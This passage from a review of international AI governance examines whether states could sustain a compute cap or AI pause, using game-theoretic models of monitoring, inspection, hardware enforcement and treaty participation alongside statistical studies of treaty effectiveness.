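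A larger payoff from cheating also makes cooperation harder to sustain. If T rises to 9, the d needed to sustain cooperation when cheating is detected after three rounds rises from 0.79 to about 0.91. If a breakout gives the cheating state a lead that no other state can counter, it receives T in every round and never drops to P, so no discount factor can make C the better choice.

The condition shows only that cooperation is possible. If each state expects the other to cheat from the start, neither gains by cooperating, so both can keep cheating even when d is high. The formula also assumes that inspection is free and accurate, but in an AI pause it would be neither.

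### Reputation, reciprocity and retaliation

The legal scholar Andrew Guzman tries to explain compliance while assuming that states are entirely selfish. Thompson lists three mechanisms from Guzman's book *How International Law Works* (2008). Reciprocity is the fear that others will stop cooperating in return. Retaliation is the fear that they will impose a punishment. Reputation is the need to seem trustworthy to find partners for later agreements. After a breach of a compute cap, for example, another party might resume its own training (reciprocity) or cut off supplies of chips (retaliation). Years later, a third state might refuse to share test data with the government that had cheated (reputation).

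*Reputational Capital and the International Criminal Court* (Opinio Juris, 2008), citing Guzman's book, notes that reciprocity and retaliation are not very effective in treaties with many members. If one member of the court shelters a suspect, the others gain nothing by sheltering suspects too. Broad agreements therefore depend heavily on reputation.

But Guzman (2001), in *The Cost of Credibility*, argues that reputation will seldom change a state's decision when the stakes are high, because the state stands to gain or lose far more than its good name is worth. This counts against Finke's expectation that great powers would keep a compute cap mainly to protect their reputations. Guzman adds that a duty to admit inspectors to nuclear sites may have lower stakes than a duty concerning the weapons themselves. On his theory, reputation could therefore lead states to report incidents and accept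 routine inspections of data centres, even if it could not lead them to keep the cap.

*Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, a law review article, challenges the idea that reputation matters little in security. Guzman counts the future treaties that a violator loses. The article adds that a state that breaks a security commitment may also persuade others that it is a threat, and they may respond by arming or forming alliances against it. A secret AI training run could have this effect, since rivals would wonder what the model was for. However, a government that expected a decisive lead might not care how rivals responded.

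States rarely let a tribunal judge them, even though a tribunal makes their promises more believable by publicly identifying whoever breaks them. By one count from 1976, fewer than 4,000 of some 17,000 registered treaties had any clause on settling disputes peacefully, and many of those clauses called only for negotiation. Guzman also argues that states avoid tribunals because a damaged reputation, unlike a fine, hurts one party without compensating the other.

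Suppose two states together gain 10 from an agreement if both keep it and nothing if either breaks it. Without a tribunal, the chance of a breach is 40%, so the agreement is worth 6. A tribunal reduces the chance to 30%, but a violator loses 3 if found guilty. The agreement is now worth 7 minus 0.9, or 6.1, so the tribunal is barely worth having. If the stakes are so high that the tribunal reduces the chance of a breach only to 39%, the value falls to about 4.9 and the states do better without it.

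This suggests that a compute treaty between Washington and Beijing would probably have no court, but a broad agreement on testing standards might have one. Guzman also finds that mistaken verdicts make tribunals less attractive and recommends judges with technical expertise, which AI disputes would require a good deal of.

### Courts, legislatures, firms and voters

Domestic theories hold that an international agreement can also give people at home a way to restrain their government. A court can order a ministry to obey a treaty that has become national law. A company that has paid for safety tests has reason to insist that its competitors pay too. If voters find out that a leader has broken a popular agreement, they may punish that leader.

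The American missile defence programme of the 1980s shows both the strength and the limits of this kind of control. The Reagan administration wanted to reinterpret the ABM Treaty to allow tests of defences in space. Congress insisted on the traditional reading, and the Defense Department set up a legal unit to check every proposed test against detailed rules. Chayes and Chayes report that the unit applied those rules conscientiously. But the rules were classified and no Soviet lawyer had approved them, so the Soviet government had little reason to trust them. An AI developer's internal compliance office would have the same difficulty convincing a foreign government.

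Domestic pressure can also encourage states to break agreements. Downs and his co-authors attribute most GATT violations to industries that wanted protection. They suggest that political leaders deliberately keep trade penalties moderate so that they can still cheat in return for enough support from an industry. A government with a struggling AI company might want the same freedom to break an AI agreement.

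Some scholars expect democracies to comply better with international agreements. In a 1998 review, the political scientist Beth Simmons observed that this argument often relies on the influence of liberal beliefs about law as well as on institutions. Chayes and Chayes doubt that democracies comply better, citing a 1972 US court ruling that Congress may renounce a treaty and no other branch can stop it.

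These theories predict that an AI treaty will hold better once legislatures have written it into law, given inspectors the power to demand records, and protected employees who report breaches. Under an agreement between the United States and China, American journalists and courts could probably expose a breach in their own country more easily than their Chinese counterparts could, so the United States would want stronger inspection rights to compensate.

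### How many states will join

In his theory of self-enforcing treaties, the economist Scott Barrett treats participation as the main problem. A coalition is stable if no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining. Barrett assumes that members choose whatever is best for the group, and that if one leaves, the rest reconsider whether restraint is worthwhile.

In the earlier example, each of ten states can restrain its AI development. A state that does so loses 3.5 and brings a benefit of 1 to every state, including itself.

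| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that leaves gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 0, because the other three stop |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 4, because the other four continue |
| 10 | 6.5 | – | 9, because the other nine continue |

Three members would each get 3 − 3.5 = −0.5, so they would abandon the agreement. This keeps a coalition of four together, because no member can leave without ending the agreement. In a coalition of five, a member can leave and rely on the other four to continue. An outsider would not join the four, because its payoff would fall from 4 to 1.5. Only a coalition of four is stable, and it produces a total gain of 26, compared with 65 under full cooperation.

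In this model, treaties attract many members when there is little to gain from them. If restraint costs 1.5, full cooperation would be worth 85, but the stable coalition has only two members and achieves 17. If restraint costs 6.5, full cooperation would be worth only 35, and a stable coalition of seven achieves 24.5. Barrett, quoted by Downs and his co-authors, judged in 1994 that the Montreal Protocol may not have improved much on what states would have done without it.

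The model therefore predicts that an AI agreement will either have many members and require little of them, or require a lot and have few members. The prediction is weaker if states are unequal, since the few with frontier developers could get most of the benefit by cooperating among themselves. It also changes if a single defector could cause a catastrophe, because every member then knows that leaving would ruin the agreement.

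### Minimum participation and side payments

Treaty designers can try to make each state's decision matter more by adding a minimum-participation clause, which keeps a treaty from taking effect until enough states have ratified it. If the ten-state treaty requires all ten to join, a state that refuses gets 0 instead of 9, so it prefers to join and get 6.5.

The clause works only if the other states would give up on cooperating when one refuses. Nine willing states could get 5.5 each by signing a new treaty without the tenth, and the tenth knows this. A high threshold also gives every necessary state a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, requires ratification by 44 named states and has never entered into force. An AI treaty could set its threshold as a share of the world's AI chips instead of a number of states, so that it would not take effect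 without the countries that matter most and no small state could block it.

Side payments compensate reluctant states for joining. Suppose the four members want a fifth, which would lose 2.5 by joining. The four would gain 1 each, so together they could pay it slightly more than 2.5 and still benefit. But each of the original four would then have a payoff of just under 0.9 and could get 4 by leaving if the other four members kept cooperating. Payments between identical states therefore enlarge a coalition only if the states that pay have some other reason to stay.

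Payments work better when states differ, because one state may lose much less from restraint than another gains from it. According to Chayes and Chayes, the Montreal Protocol was the first treaty whose parties promised developing countries significant financial help with the costs of compliance. Leading AI states might offer others access to computing power or advanced models in return for restraint. They could also penalize a single violator by withdrawing its access.

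### When stronger enforcement deters signing

A harsh penalty discourages cheating but may also discourage joining, because inspectors can wrongly accuse honest states. Suppose membership is worth 2 to a state that follows the rules, and secret cheating would bring it 3 more. Inspectors catch a cheat 50% of the time and wrongly accuse an honest state 10% of the time. Cheating raises the chance of a penalty by 40 percentage points, so the penalty must exceed 7.5 to deter it. An honest state will join if the penalty is below 20, because its expected loss from a false accusation is then less than the 2 it gains from membership.

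If false accusations rise to 20%, the penalty must be above 10 to deter cheating and below 10 to attract honest members, so no penalty works. If false accusations stay at 10% but inspectors catch only 25% of cheats, both limits are 20, and again no penalty works. Better inspection is therefore more useful than harsher punishment, because it deters cheating without driving honest states away.

In 1998, the political scientist James Fearon identified another drawback of effective enforcement. Cooperation in a repeated game is easier to sustain when states care a great deal about the future. But these states also have more reason to hold out for better terms, because they will have to live with those terms for longer.

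Suppose a state loses 1 point for each month without an AI agreement, but could eventually win better terms by holding out, worth an extra 0.5 points a month. If it expects the agreement to last a year, the better terms are worth 6 points, so holding out for more than six months would lose it more than it could gain. If it expects the agreement to last ten years, the better terms are worth 60 points, and it might hold out for years. The other side can make the same calculation, so both may delay an agreement that each would keep once it was signed.

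Fearon's argument applies strongly to a compute cap, which could fix the relative positions of the United States and China for as long as it lasted. If talks deadlocked for a long time, the two might be bargaining hard because they expected a deal to hold, so the deadlock would not prove that they were unable to enforce one. Negotiators could lower the stakes by letting the cap expire after two years unless both sides renewed it. That would make the agreement easier to sign but also harder to enforce, because a state that cheated would have less future cooperation to lose.

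## Formal models of two rivals limiting AI development

An agreement between the United States and China would cover most frontier AI development, so several theorists have modelled a pact between just two rivals. Their conclusions depend heavily on what each government would do if it knew the other was limiting development.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence, or AI much smarter than people, is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each state prefers restraint if its rival also holds back, and races only if it expects the rival to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing whether or not its rival races.

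Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race: that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about their own survival. They say that these assumptions make racing extremely dangerous. A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its deterrent would have reason to attack the superintelligence project before it finished. A system that could defeat a great power's army could also destroy the state that built it, if people lost control of it. And whoever commanded the system would have the same advantage over their own country's legislature and courts.

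In Katzke and Futerman's numerical example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let p be the probability one state assigns to its rival holding back. Holding back is worth 10p, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. The state should hold back if p is above 1/9, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

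The threshold is sensitive to the value of racing alone. If that value were 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be at least 50% confident that its rival would also limit development. If it were 11, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of confidence would be enough.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of their series on AI chips with built-in security processors, offer a way to work out which game two states are in. They give the agreement a value of 1 to each state. Let V be the value of winning a race, q the chance that a race ends in catastrophe for both sides, and f the chance that the first state to defect would win if there were no catastrophe. Losing is worth 0. A state prefers to keep the agreement if

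V × (1 − q) × f < 1.

If V is 1.5 and q is 10%, the agreement is stable as long as f is below 0.74. If V is 2, f must be below 0.56, although raising q to 33% brings the limit back to about 0.75. When q is above 1 − 1/V, even certain victory would not justify defecting. (The paper prints this last threshold as 1/V, which does not follow from its own inequality.)

The dispute is therefore about how much governments want to win and how dangerous they think a race is. Aarne and Petrie support their 10% figure with a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. But ministers decide whether to keep a treaty, and they may not share the researchers' fears. Aarne and Petrie also treat defeat by a rival as no better than extinction. They admit that this is unrealistic and that correcting it could make defection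 more tempting.

Katzke and Futerman's argument is persuasive if governments accept its premises. A government that trusts its engineers to control its AI, or that wants dominance as well as survival, could still face a prisoner's dilemma. No government can observe its rival's beliefs directly, so even one that prefers mutual restraint has reason to ask for monitoring.

### What rivals know about each other's progress

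Monitoring can also reveal who is ahead. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states racing to introduce a powerful military technology that could cause a disaster for all of them. In the model, a state that puts more effort into safety performs worse in the race. The paper compares cases in which capabilities are unknown, known privately or known publicly.

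Races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. Revealing capabilities makes states compete less if they discover a wide gap between them, but gives them reason to compete harder and neglect safety if they discover they are close.

Disclosing how close two rivals are in AI development can lower or raise the risk of disaster. In a hypothetical example, suppose two governments think they are equally likely to be level or far apart, and the risk is 20% while they remain unsure. If they learned the truth, the risk would be 5% if they were far apart and 30% if they were level. The average would be 17.5%, which is below 20%, so disclosure would reduce the risk. If the risk between level rivals were 45% instead, the average would be 25%, and disclosure would increase the risk.

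If two close rivals shared detailed scores from capability tests, each might learn that being slightly less cautious would put it in the lead. Sharing incident reports would reveal less about who was ahead.

The size of the gap also affects what the two sides can offer each other. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses a self-enforcing pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for being ahead are high, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. A laggard that is close behind may prefer to try to overtake, and a leader that is far ahead has little reason to share its discoveries. A related model, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, finds that a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, will not use a risky technology unless it catches up with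 the leader. The leader would then want to know how long catching up might take.

### How much monitoring deters a breakout

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates that time and uses it to work out how much monitoring an AI pause would need. In the main example, two countries agree to stop improving their most capable models for 36 months but continue safety research. One country starts six months behind the other.

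Gan assumes that both face a prisoner's dilemma and gives each country the same four payoffs.

| Symbol | What happens | Payoff in the example |
|---|---|---|
| T | The country breaks out and its rival does not respond | 3.2 |
| C | Both keep the pause | 2.5 |
| R | Both race | 1.0 |
| S | The country keeps waiting while its rival breaks out | 0.6 |

These payoffs come from simpler assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and strategic control is worth 4, which they split equally unless one breaks out and takes it all. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither country advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. C is therefore 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, and T is 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

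Three more symbols describe the monitoring:

- m is its intensity, measured as the average number of findings a month that it would produce against a secret programme.
- w is the response window in months.
- u is the cost to each country of one unit of m.

The countries first agree on m, and each pays um up front. Each then chooses whether to keep the pause or secretly advance. If monitors discover a breakout within the window, the other country restarts its own programme and both get R. If they discover it after the window or never, the country that broke out gets T and the other gets S.

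The chance of a finding within the window is 1 − e^(−mw), where e is about 2.718. Keeping the pause is at least as good as breaking out if

C ≥ e^(−mw) × T + (1 − e^(−mw)) × R,

which rearranges to

m ≥ ln[(T − R)/(C − R)]/w,

where ln is the natural logarithm. This is the minimum monitoring that deters a breakout. It resembles the condition for cooperation in a repeated game, except that the countries now have to pay for detection.

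A country will join only if the pause is still worth at least as much as a race after it has paid for monitoring. That requires C − um ≥ R, or

m ≤ (C − R)/u.

A country's maximum is the most monitoring it will accept. When two countries have different limits, cooperation is possible if some level of monitoring meets both minimums without exceeding either maximum.

In the example, w is 12 months and u is 27. The minimum is ln(2.2/1.5)/12, or about 0.032 findings a month (one every 31 months on average). The maximum is 1.5/27, or about 0.056. The minimum is below the maximum, so the two countries can do enough monitoring to make a pause work. They could still end up racing if each expected the other to, as in a repeated game.

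The dispute about trust dilemmas affects how much monitoring is needed. If C were higher than T, the logarithm in the formula would be negative and deterring cheating would require no monitoring. Monitoring would then serve only to reassure each country about the other.

### Why a 32% chance of detection is enough

The minimum level of monitoring that deters a breakout has only a 32% chance of discovering it in time. This is enough because a successful breakout brings a country little more than the pause does. Success gives it 3.2 instead of the 2.5 it gets from the pause, a gain of 0.7. If monitors catch it, it gets 1.0, a loss of 1.5. A 68% chance of gaining 0.7 and a 32% chance of losing 1.5 cancel out, so any further monitoring makes breaking out worse than keeping to the pause.

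But if a country tried to break out anyway, it would succeed 68% of the time. The pause is therefore safe only if both governments have roughly these payoffs and act on them. If a successful breakout were worth 4 instead of 3.2, the minimum rate would rise to about 0.058 findings a month, just above what the countries would accept.

A government might refuse to rely on its estimate of a rival's motives and insist that nine breakouts in ten should fail. That would take about 0.19 findings a month, more than three times the rate the countries could reach by spending their entire gain from cooperation on monitoring. At that maximum rate, they would detect only about 49% of breakouts in time.

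Deterrence also requires a believable threat to restart. In the example, a country that discovers a breakout will race, because it gets 1.0 by racing and 0.6 by continuing to wait. The threat is no longer believable if a race is much more dangerous. In the scenario from which Gan takes some of the inputs, a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, compared with 2.3% for a completed 36-month pause. With those risks in the game, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so no amount of monitoring can deter its rival. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous. At the original monitoring cost, the agreement can then hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

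This complicates Katzke and Futerman's claim that greater danger makes cooperation easier. The claim holds if both governments recognise the danger. If only one does, that government will be reluctant to restart, and its less worried rival has more reason to cheat.

### Why the agreement runs out

In Gan's example, a pause stops the countries from improving their models but not from installing more chips. Their computing power doubles every six months, but quadrupling it only doubles their research capacity, so research capacity doubles every year. If the follower starts a secret programme a year into the pause, it has the same models as on the first day but twice the research capacity, so it needs less time to catch up with the leader.

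At the start, the follower would take 12 months to catch up, even though it is only six months behind. This is because it initially makes about 81% of its progress by absorbing the leader's ideas, and it has fewer left to absorb as it gets closer. Gan treats the catch-up time as the response window, assuming that the leader can restart immediately.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed to deter | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
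|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The countries will pay for enough monitoring to deter a breakout only if the window is at least 6.9 months. The window shrinks to that length at month 18.9. After that, the monitoring needed would leave each country with a payoff below the 1.0 it could get by racing, so neither would agree to pay for it. The gap between their AI models is still the same as on the first day, so a government that watched only the models would miss the change.

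Halving the cost of monitoring doubles the amount the countries can afford and reduces the necessary window to about 3.4 months. The agreement can then last until month 31.8, after which too little of the pause remains for a breakout to succeed. If the cost doubles, the most monitoring the countries can afford yields about 0.028 findings a month, which is below the 0.032 needed on the first day, so the pause can never start.

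Slow responses also make support for the agreement end sooner. If the leader needs one month to restart after a finding, support ends at month 14.8. If it needs two, support ends at month 10.9. Support also ends at month 10.9 if computing power doubles every three months instead of six. The window shrinks only because computing power grows, so a treaty that capped the number of chips as well as the size of training runs would slow or stop the shrinking.

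Gan finds that an agreement is harder to sustain between closer rivals. A follower that had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is too expensive at the original cost but affordable at half that cost. Scher and colleagues estimate that China would catch up with a paused United States in about six months, which is also less than the 6.9 months that the example requires.

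A shared safety programme can help the countries sustain a compute limit for longer by making the pause safer. In Gan's simulation, the risk of catastrophe under a 36-month pause falls by about a third if the follower has to match the leader's safety research and inspectors can confirm that it does. Applying the same reduction to the game raises C from 2.5 to 2.6 and extends support for the pause to month 25.5.

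Gan's paper is a single-author preprint. Its payoffs and monitoring costs are illustrative, and Gan says that no evidence guides the values given to survival and strategic control, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. The condition for cooperation is simple enough to check by hand, but the dates also depend on a chain of assumptions about how AI progress works.

Gan's assumption that a breakout is decisive once the follower passes the leader's paused models is especially doubtful. In the simulation, the leader still reaches the most advanced level of AI first, even if the follower breaks out on the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months. The game therefore applies only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a state could use it to attack. Gan also assumes that monitors never make false accusations, and does not model repeated renewals, which might make cooperation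 easier.

### What inspectors might learn

Gan counts the resources spent on monitoring but not the secrets that inspectors might discover. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, instead treat the inspection budget as negligible compared with the cost of an arms race, and argue that the main obstacle is a trade-off between transparency and security.

In their model, one state monitors another that might secretly arm. Monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would do better by using the information to attack or to build up its own forces. A deal is possible only if some level of openness meets both conditions. If spies and satellites already reveal enough, the states can make a deal without inspections.

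If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Inspectors could then have complete access and would notice a breach immediately. The other state could respond as quickly as it would have without a deal, so it would lose nothing by trying one.

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three historical periods. One is the period after the Gulf War of 1991, when the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had hidden much of its earlier nuclear programme, so satellites and spies could not provide that proof. Inspectors would have needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that concealed weapons work and also protected him. But the United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed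 inspections mainly at these sites. American officials took this as evidence of hidden weapons and invaded in 2003, although Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build and spies could easily see it in the shipyard, so the naval treaties needed no inspections. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian planes to bombers, so any limit on air forces would have required inspectors. Britain refused to admit them, partly because they would have discovered how low its military stocks were, and France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it.

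During the Cold War, talks in 1964 on freezing nuclear forces failed. Similar talks later produced the SALT I agreement, after satellites had become good enough to check compliance. Smaller missiles on mobile launchers could still evade satellites. The United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on these missiles, but American officials eventually realised that they could not accept such inspections at their own sites. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty succeeded with narrower rules. At one missile factory, for example, a sensor could identify banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones.

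These three arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, but they are not a random sample. Coe and Vaynman rely largely on what officials said to judge how severe the trade-off was, and those officials may have had other reasons to resist inspections. The comparisons within each period are more convincing. The same governments in the same years agreed to limit ships but not aircraft, and the two rounds of INF talks covered similar weapons but ended differently once the inspection rules changed. But Soviet politics had also changed between those rounds.

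### The same trade-off in AI

An inspector checking a data centre for forbidden training might also see military work, a company's algorithms or weaknesses in its security. Katzke and Futerman accept that this makes controls on AI in general unlikely to succeed, because military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and both will be widespread. They are more optimistic about controls on superintelligence projects. Such projects would need the largest data centres, and states could keep these separate from the computers that run military AI.

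That separation may be difficult in practice. In Gan's model, a developer uses the same chips to serve customers, improve its models and do safety research, so an inspector who found a very large data centre would still have to learn what it was being used for. Katzke and Futerman also note that control would become harder if developers could spread a training run across many sites or do it with much less computing power.

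Adding the value of lost secrets to Gan's unit cost roughly combines the two models. If lost secrets add 5 to the original 27, support for the pause ends around month 14 instead of month 18.9. If they add more than 20, the pause cannot start. The real effect could be worse, because a rival might use the information against the country that admitted the inspectors.

The Iraqi case also suggests that states should interpret refusals carefully. A government that keeps inspectors out of a data centre may be hiding a forbidden training run, or it may be protecting an unrelated military system. An AI agreement that treated every refusal as a breach could cause the response it was meant to prevent.

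### Verification or enforcement by hardware

The security processors that Aarne and Petrie describe could support two kinds of agreement. In a verification-based agreement, chips would report what their owners were doing with them, and states would respond to any breach themselves. In a hardware-enforced agreement, chips would block forbidden computations, and changing the rules would require digital approval from all or most member states.

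Aarne and Petrie think that verification would probably be more stable than hardware enforcement, although a state could not abandon a hardware-enforced agreement simply by deciding to. If a state breaks a verification-based agreement, its rivals can resume their own training as soon as they find out, so the first defector's chance of winning, f, stays near 0.5. Under hardware enforcement, if a state discovers how to bypass the restrictions on its own chips, its rivals may take much longer to unlock theirs. The defecting state might also refuse to approve any change to the rules.

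Suppose V is still 1.5 and q is still 10%, and f is 0.55 under verification and 0.85 for a state that has found a way around hardware restrictions (both values of f are invented). Defecting is then worth about 0.74 under verification and 1.15 under hardware enforcement. Keeping either agreement is worth 1, so a state would defect only from the hardware-enforced agreement.

The comparison is less one-sided if the restrictions are hard to bypass. If only one attempt in five succeeds and the rest lead to an even race, an attempt is worth about 0.77, and a state would not make one. However, a state could secretly look for a weakness and defect only if it found one. This would be especially dangerous if the weakness were a software flaw that worked on thousands of chips at once. Having to tamper with each chip physically would give other states more time to react.

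Using Gan's figures, if the time needed to unlock chips delayed a restart by two months, support for the pause would end at month 10.9, eight months earlier than in the main example. Restrictions that also slowed the state trying to break out would offset some or all of those eight months.

Verification also has a weakness. States keep large stocks of unrestricted chips, so they could all immediately begin the prohibited training if the agreement collapsed. Aarne and Petrie also accept that hardware enforcement would be more stable if a state could gain a decisive lead within hours, before anyone could respond, but they did not consider this plausible in 2025. Even if a forbidden training run took only hours, turning the resulting model into a decisive advantage would probably take longer.

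Hardware enforcement could also reduce the need for intrusive inspections. If chips reliably blocked forbidden work, inspectors would have less reason to find out what else the chips were used for. States would therefore have to weigh the benefit of exposing fewer secrets against the risk that one state might escape the restrictions while the others were still bound by them. Aarne and Petrie suggest combining the two approaches by having chips block only certain especially dangerous kinds of training and having states share verified test results for other powerful models. Compliant states would then have fewer restrictions to remove before they could respond to a breach.

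## Statistical studies of which treaties work

Statistical studies compare how states behaved with and without a treaty, often across dozens of countries and several decades, whereas formal models rest on assumptions about what governments want. The studies below are the broadest evidence on whether treaties change what states do, though none covers an AI agreement and few concern security.

### A review of 224 studies

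In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) reviewed this research across every field of treaty-making. They searched 11 databases, screened 24,096 records and found 224 studies that estimated the effect of a treaty between more than two countries. They then combined the estimates from the 82 higher-quality studies in a meta-analysis.

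Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect when the studies in each field were pooled.

Some treaties may have backfired. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the most harmful results in the review, including an association with more child labour. GATT, a trade agreement, was associated with less child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards and then ignore them. That explanation is doubtful, because there is almost no evidence that ratifying such treaties brings a state more aid, economic agreements or praise.

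The team also compared four design features of treaties outside trade and finance. Treaties with enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, tended to be more effective. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency rules made no measurable difference.

An AI treaty may still need inspectors. Penalties deter little if breaches go undetected, and comparing treaties one feature at a time can miss the value of combining penalties with inspection. States also choose whether to accept penalties, and those that plan to comply have less to fear from them. Treaties with enforcement may therefore do better partly because they attract members that are more willing to comply.

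The published plan for the review, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, listed policy field and enforcement among the comparisons to make, so the team did not choose them after seeing the results. But the results also depend on the definition of enforcement. The plan included "naming and shaming", whereas Poirier and Hoffman give sanctions and expulsion as their examples. An AI inspectorate that published the names of violators would count as enforcement under a broad definition but as transparency under a narrow one.

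### Why effects are easier to find in trade

To compare outcomes as different as trade flows and child labour, the team converted each result into a z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). A large z-statistic means the effect is probably not zero, but the effect may be small. Suppose a trade treaty raises trade by 5%, with a standard error of 1 point, and a security treaty cuts the risk of war by 20%, with a standard error of 15 points. The z-statistics are 5 and 1.3. The security treaty has the larger estimated effect, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a true effect of zero.

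Trade studies can reach this precision because trade produces so much data. A hundred countries form 4,950 pairs, and 30 years of records give 148,500 observations of how much each pair traded. The same countries and years give only 3,000 observations of whether a government was seeking nuclear weapons, and in almost all of them it was not. Trade treaties may look more effective partly because their results are easier to measure. They may also work better, since a large country can gain economically by retaliating against a breach.

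*Does the WTO promote trade?*, a separate meta-analysis of 2,547 estimates from 71 papers, supports the finding on trade. It found that the WTO increases trade on average, but the estimates varied widely with each study's methods, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* has much less evidence about security treaties than its title suggests. Poirier and Hoffman write that many treaties outside trade and finance have either failed or lacked rigorous study. Their review also left out treaties between two countries, including the main nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, which are among the closest precedents for a compute cap between the United States and China.

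Poirier and Hoffman also report that treaties negotiated in smaller forums tended to have larger effects, perhaps because states in large forums weaken a text until everyone can accept it. This finding would favour starting an AI agreement with a few states. But the forums that did well were economic bodies such as the WTO and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, so their success may have come from their subject rather than their size.

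### How a useless treaty can look effective

States choose which treaties to join, so members may behave differently from outsiders even if a treaty has no effect. Suppose a treaty requires governments to test AI models before release. Of 100 states, 50 are willing to test and 50 are reluctant. With or without the treaty, 80% of the willing states and 20% of the reluctant ones test their models. Most of the willing states join and most of the reluctant ones stay out, so members test at a higher rate than outsiders.

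| | Willing states | Reluctant states | States that test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 45 | 5 | 36 + 1 = 37 of 50 (74%) |
| Outsiders | 5 | 45 | 4 + 9 = 13 of 50 (26%) |

Members are 48 percentage points more likely to test, even though the treaty has not changed any state's behavior. A researcher who knew which states were willing to test would find no difference between willing members and willing non-members. But willingness is hard to observe, and measures such as wealth or democracy capture only part of it.

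Selection can also hide a real effect. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) gives the example of a drug that sick people take and healthy people avoid. Even if the drug works, the people who took it may still be in worse health than those who didn't. Similarly, if states reserve strict oversight for the problems where they most expect cheating, treaties with strict oversight could have poor compliance records even if the oversight helps.

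### The dispute over IMF Article VIII

Von Stein mainly studies Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) treaty, which many members have accepted. A country that accepts it agrees to let its residents obtain and use currency freely to pay foreigners for imports and other current transactions. The IMF does not directly reward countries for accepting the article or punish those that refuse. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, argued that governments accept it to convince investors that they will keep payments free, because breaking a legal promise would damage their reputation.

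The data cover up to 133 countries between 1967 and 1997. Countries restricted payments in 26% of the yearly observations if they had accepted Article VIII, compared with 76% if they had not. Simmons allowed for measurable differences, such as economic growth and currency reserves, and still found that acceptance made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely.

Von Stein doubted that the promise itself explained this difference. The IMF usually urged countries to accept Article VIII only after they had removed most of their restrictions. Among countries that eventually accepted, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in roughly the four years before they accepted. A government's commitment to open markets might have led it both to remove restrictions and to accept Article VIII.

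To allow for such hidden influences, she estimated three equations together. One predicts whether a country accepts Article VIII, and the other two predict restrictions, one for countries that have accepted and one for those that have not. If countries that are unexpectedly likely to accept are also unexpectedly unlikely to restrict payments, that pattern is attributed in the model to hidden influences instead of the treaty. The estimated effect fell to 13 points in the first year after a country lifted its restrictions, and to almost nothing after that.

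*The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (Simmons and Hopkins, 2005) replied that a treaty can select willing governments and also restrain them later, when they are tempted to break their promise. Some governments may also have lifted restrictions early because they planned to accept Article VIII, in which case the early change was an effect of the treaty.

They also challenged von Stein's statistics. One variable in the model perfectly identified countries that had already accepted, which makes the standard method of estimation unreliable. When they reran the model without its correction for hidden influences, the estimated effect in the first year after a restriction rose from 13 points to 16. The correction therefore explained only about 3 of the 14 points between von Stein's estimate and Simmons's original one. Most of the rest came from other choices, such as how each model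 accounted for a country's recent restrictions.

Simmons and Hopkins then used matching, which pairs each country that accepted with a similar one that did not. They found partners for 42 to 47 of 66 cases, depending on how they filled in missing data. The paired countries had similar economies and restricted payments equally often over the previous four years. They used openness to foreign capital and membership of GATT or the WTO as signs of a government's commitment to open markets.

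| Method | Estimated fall in the chance of restrictions |
|---|---|
| Simple comparison | 50 points |
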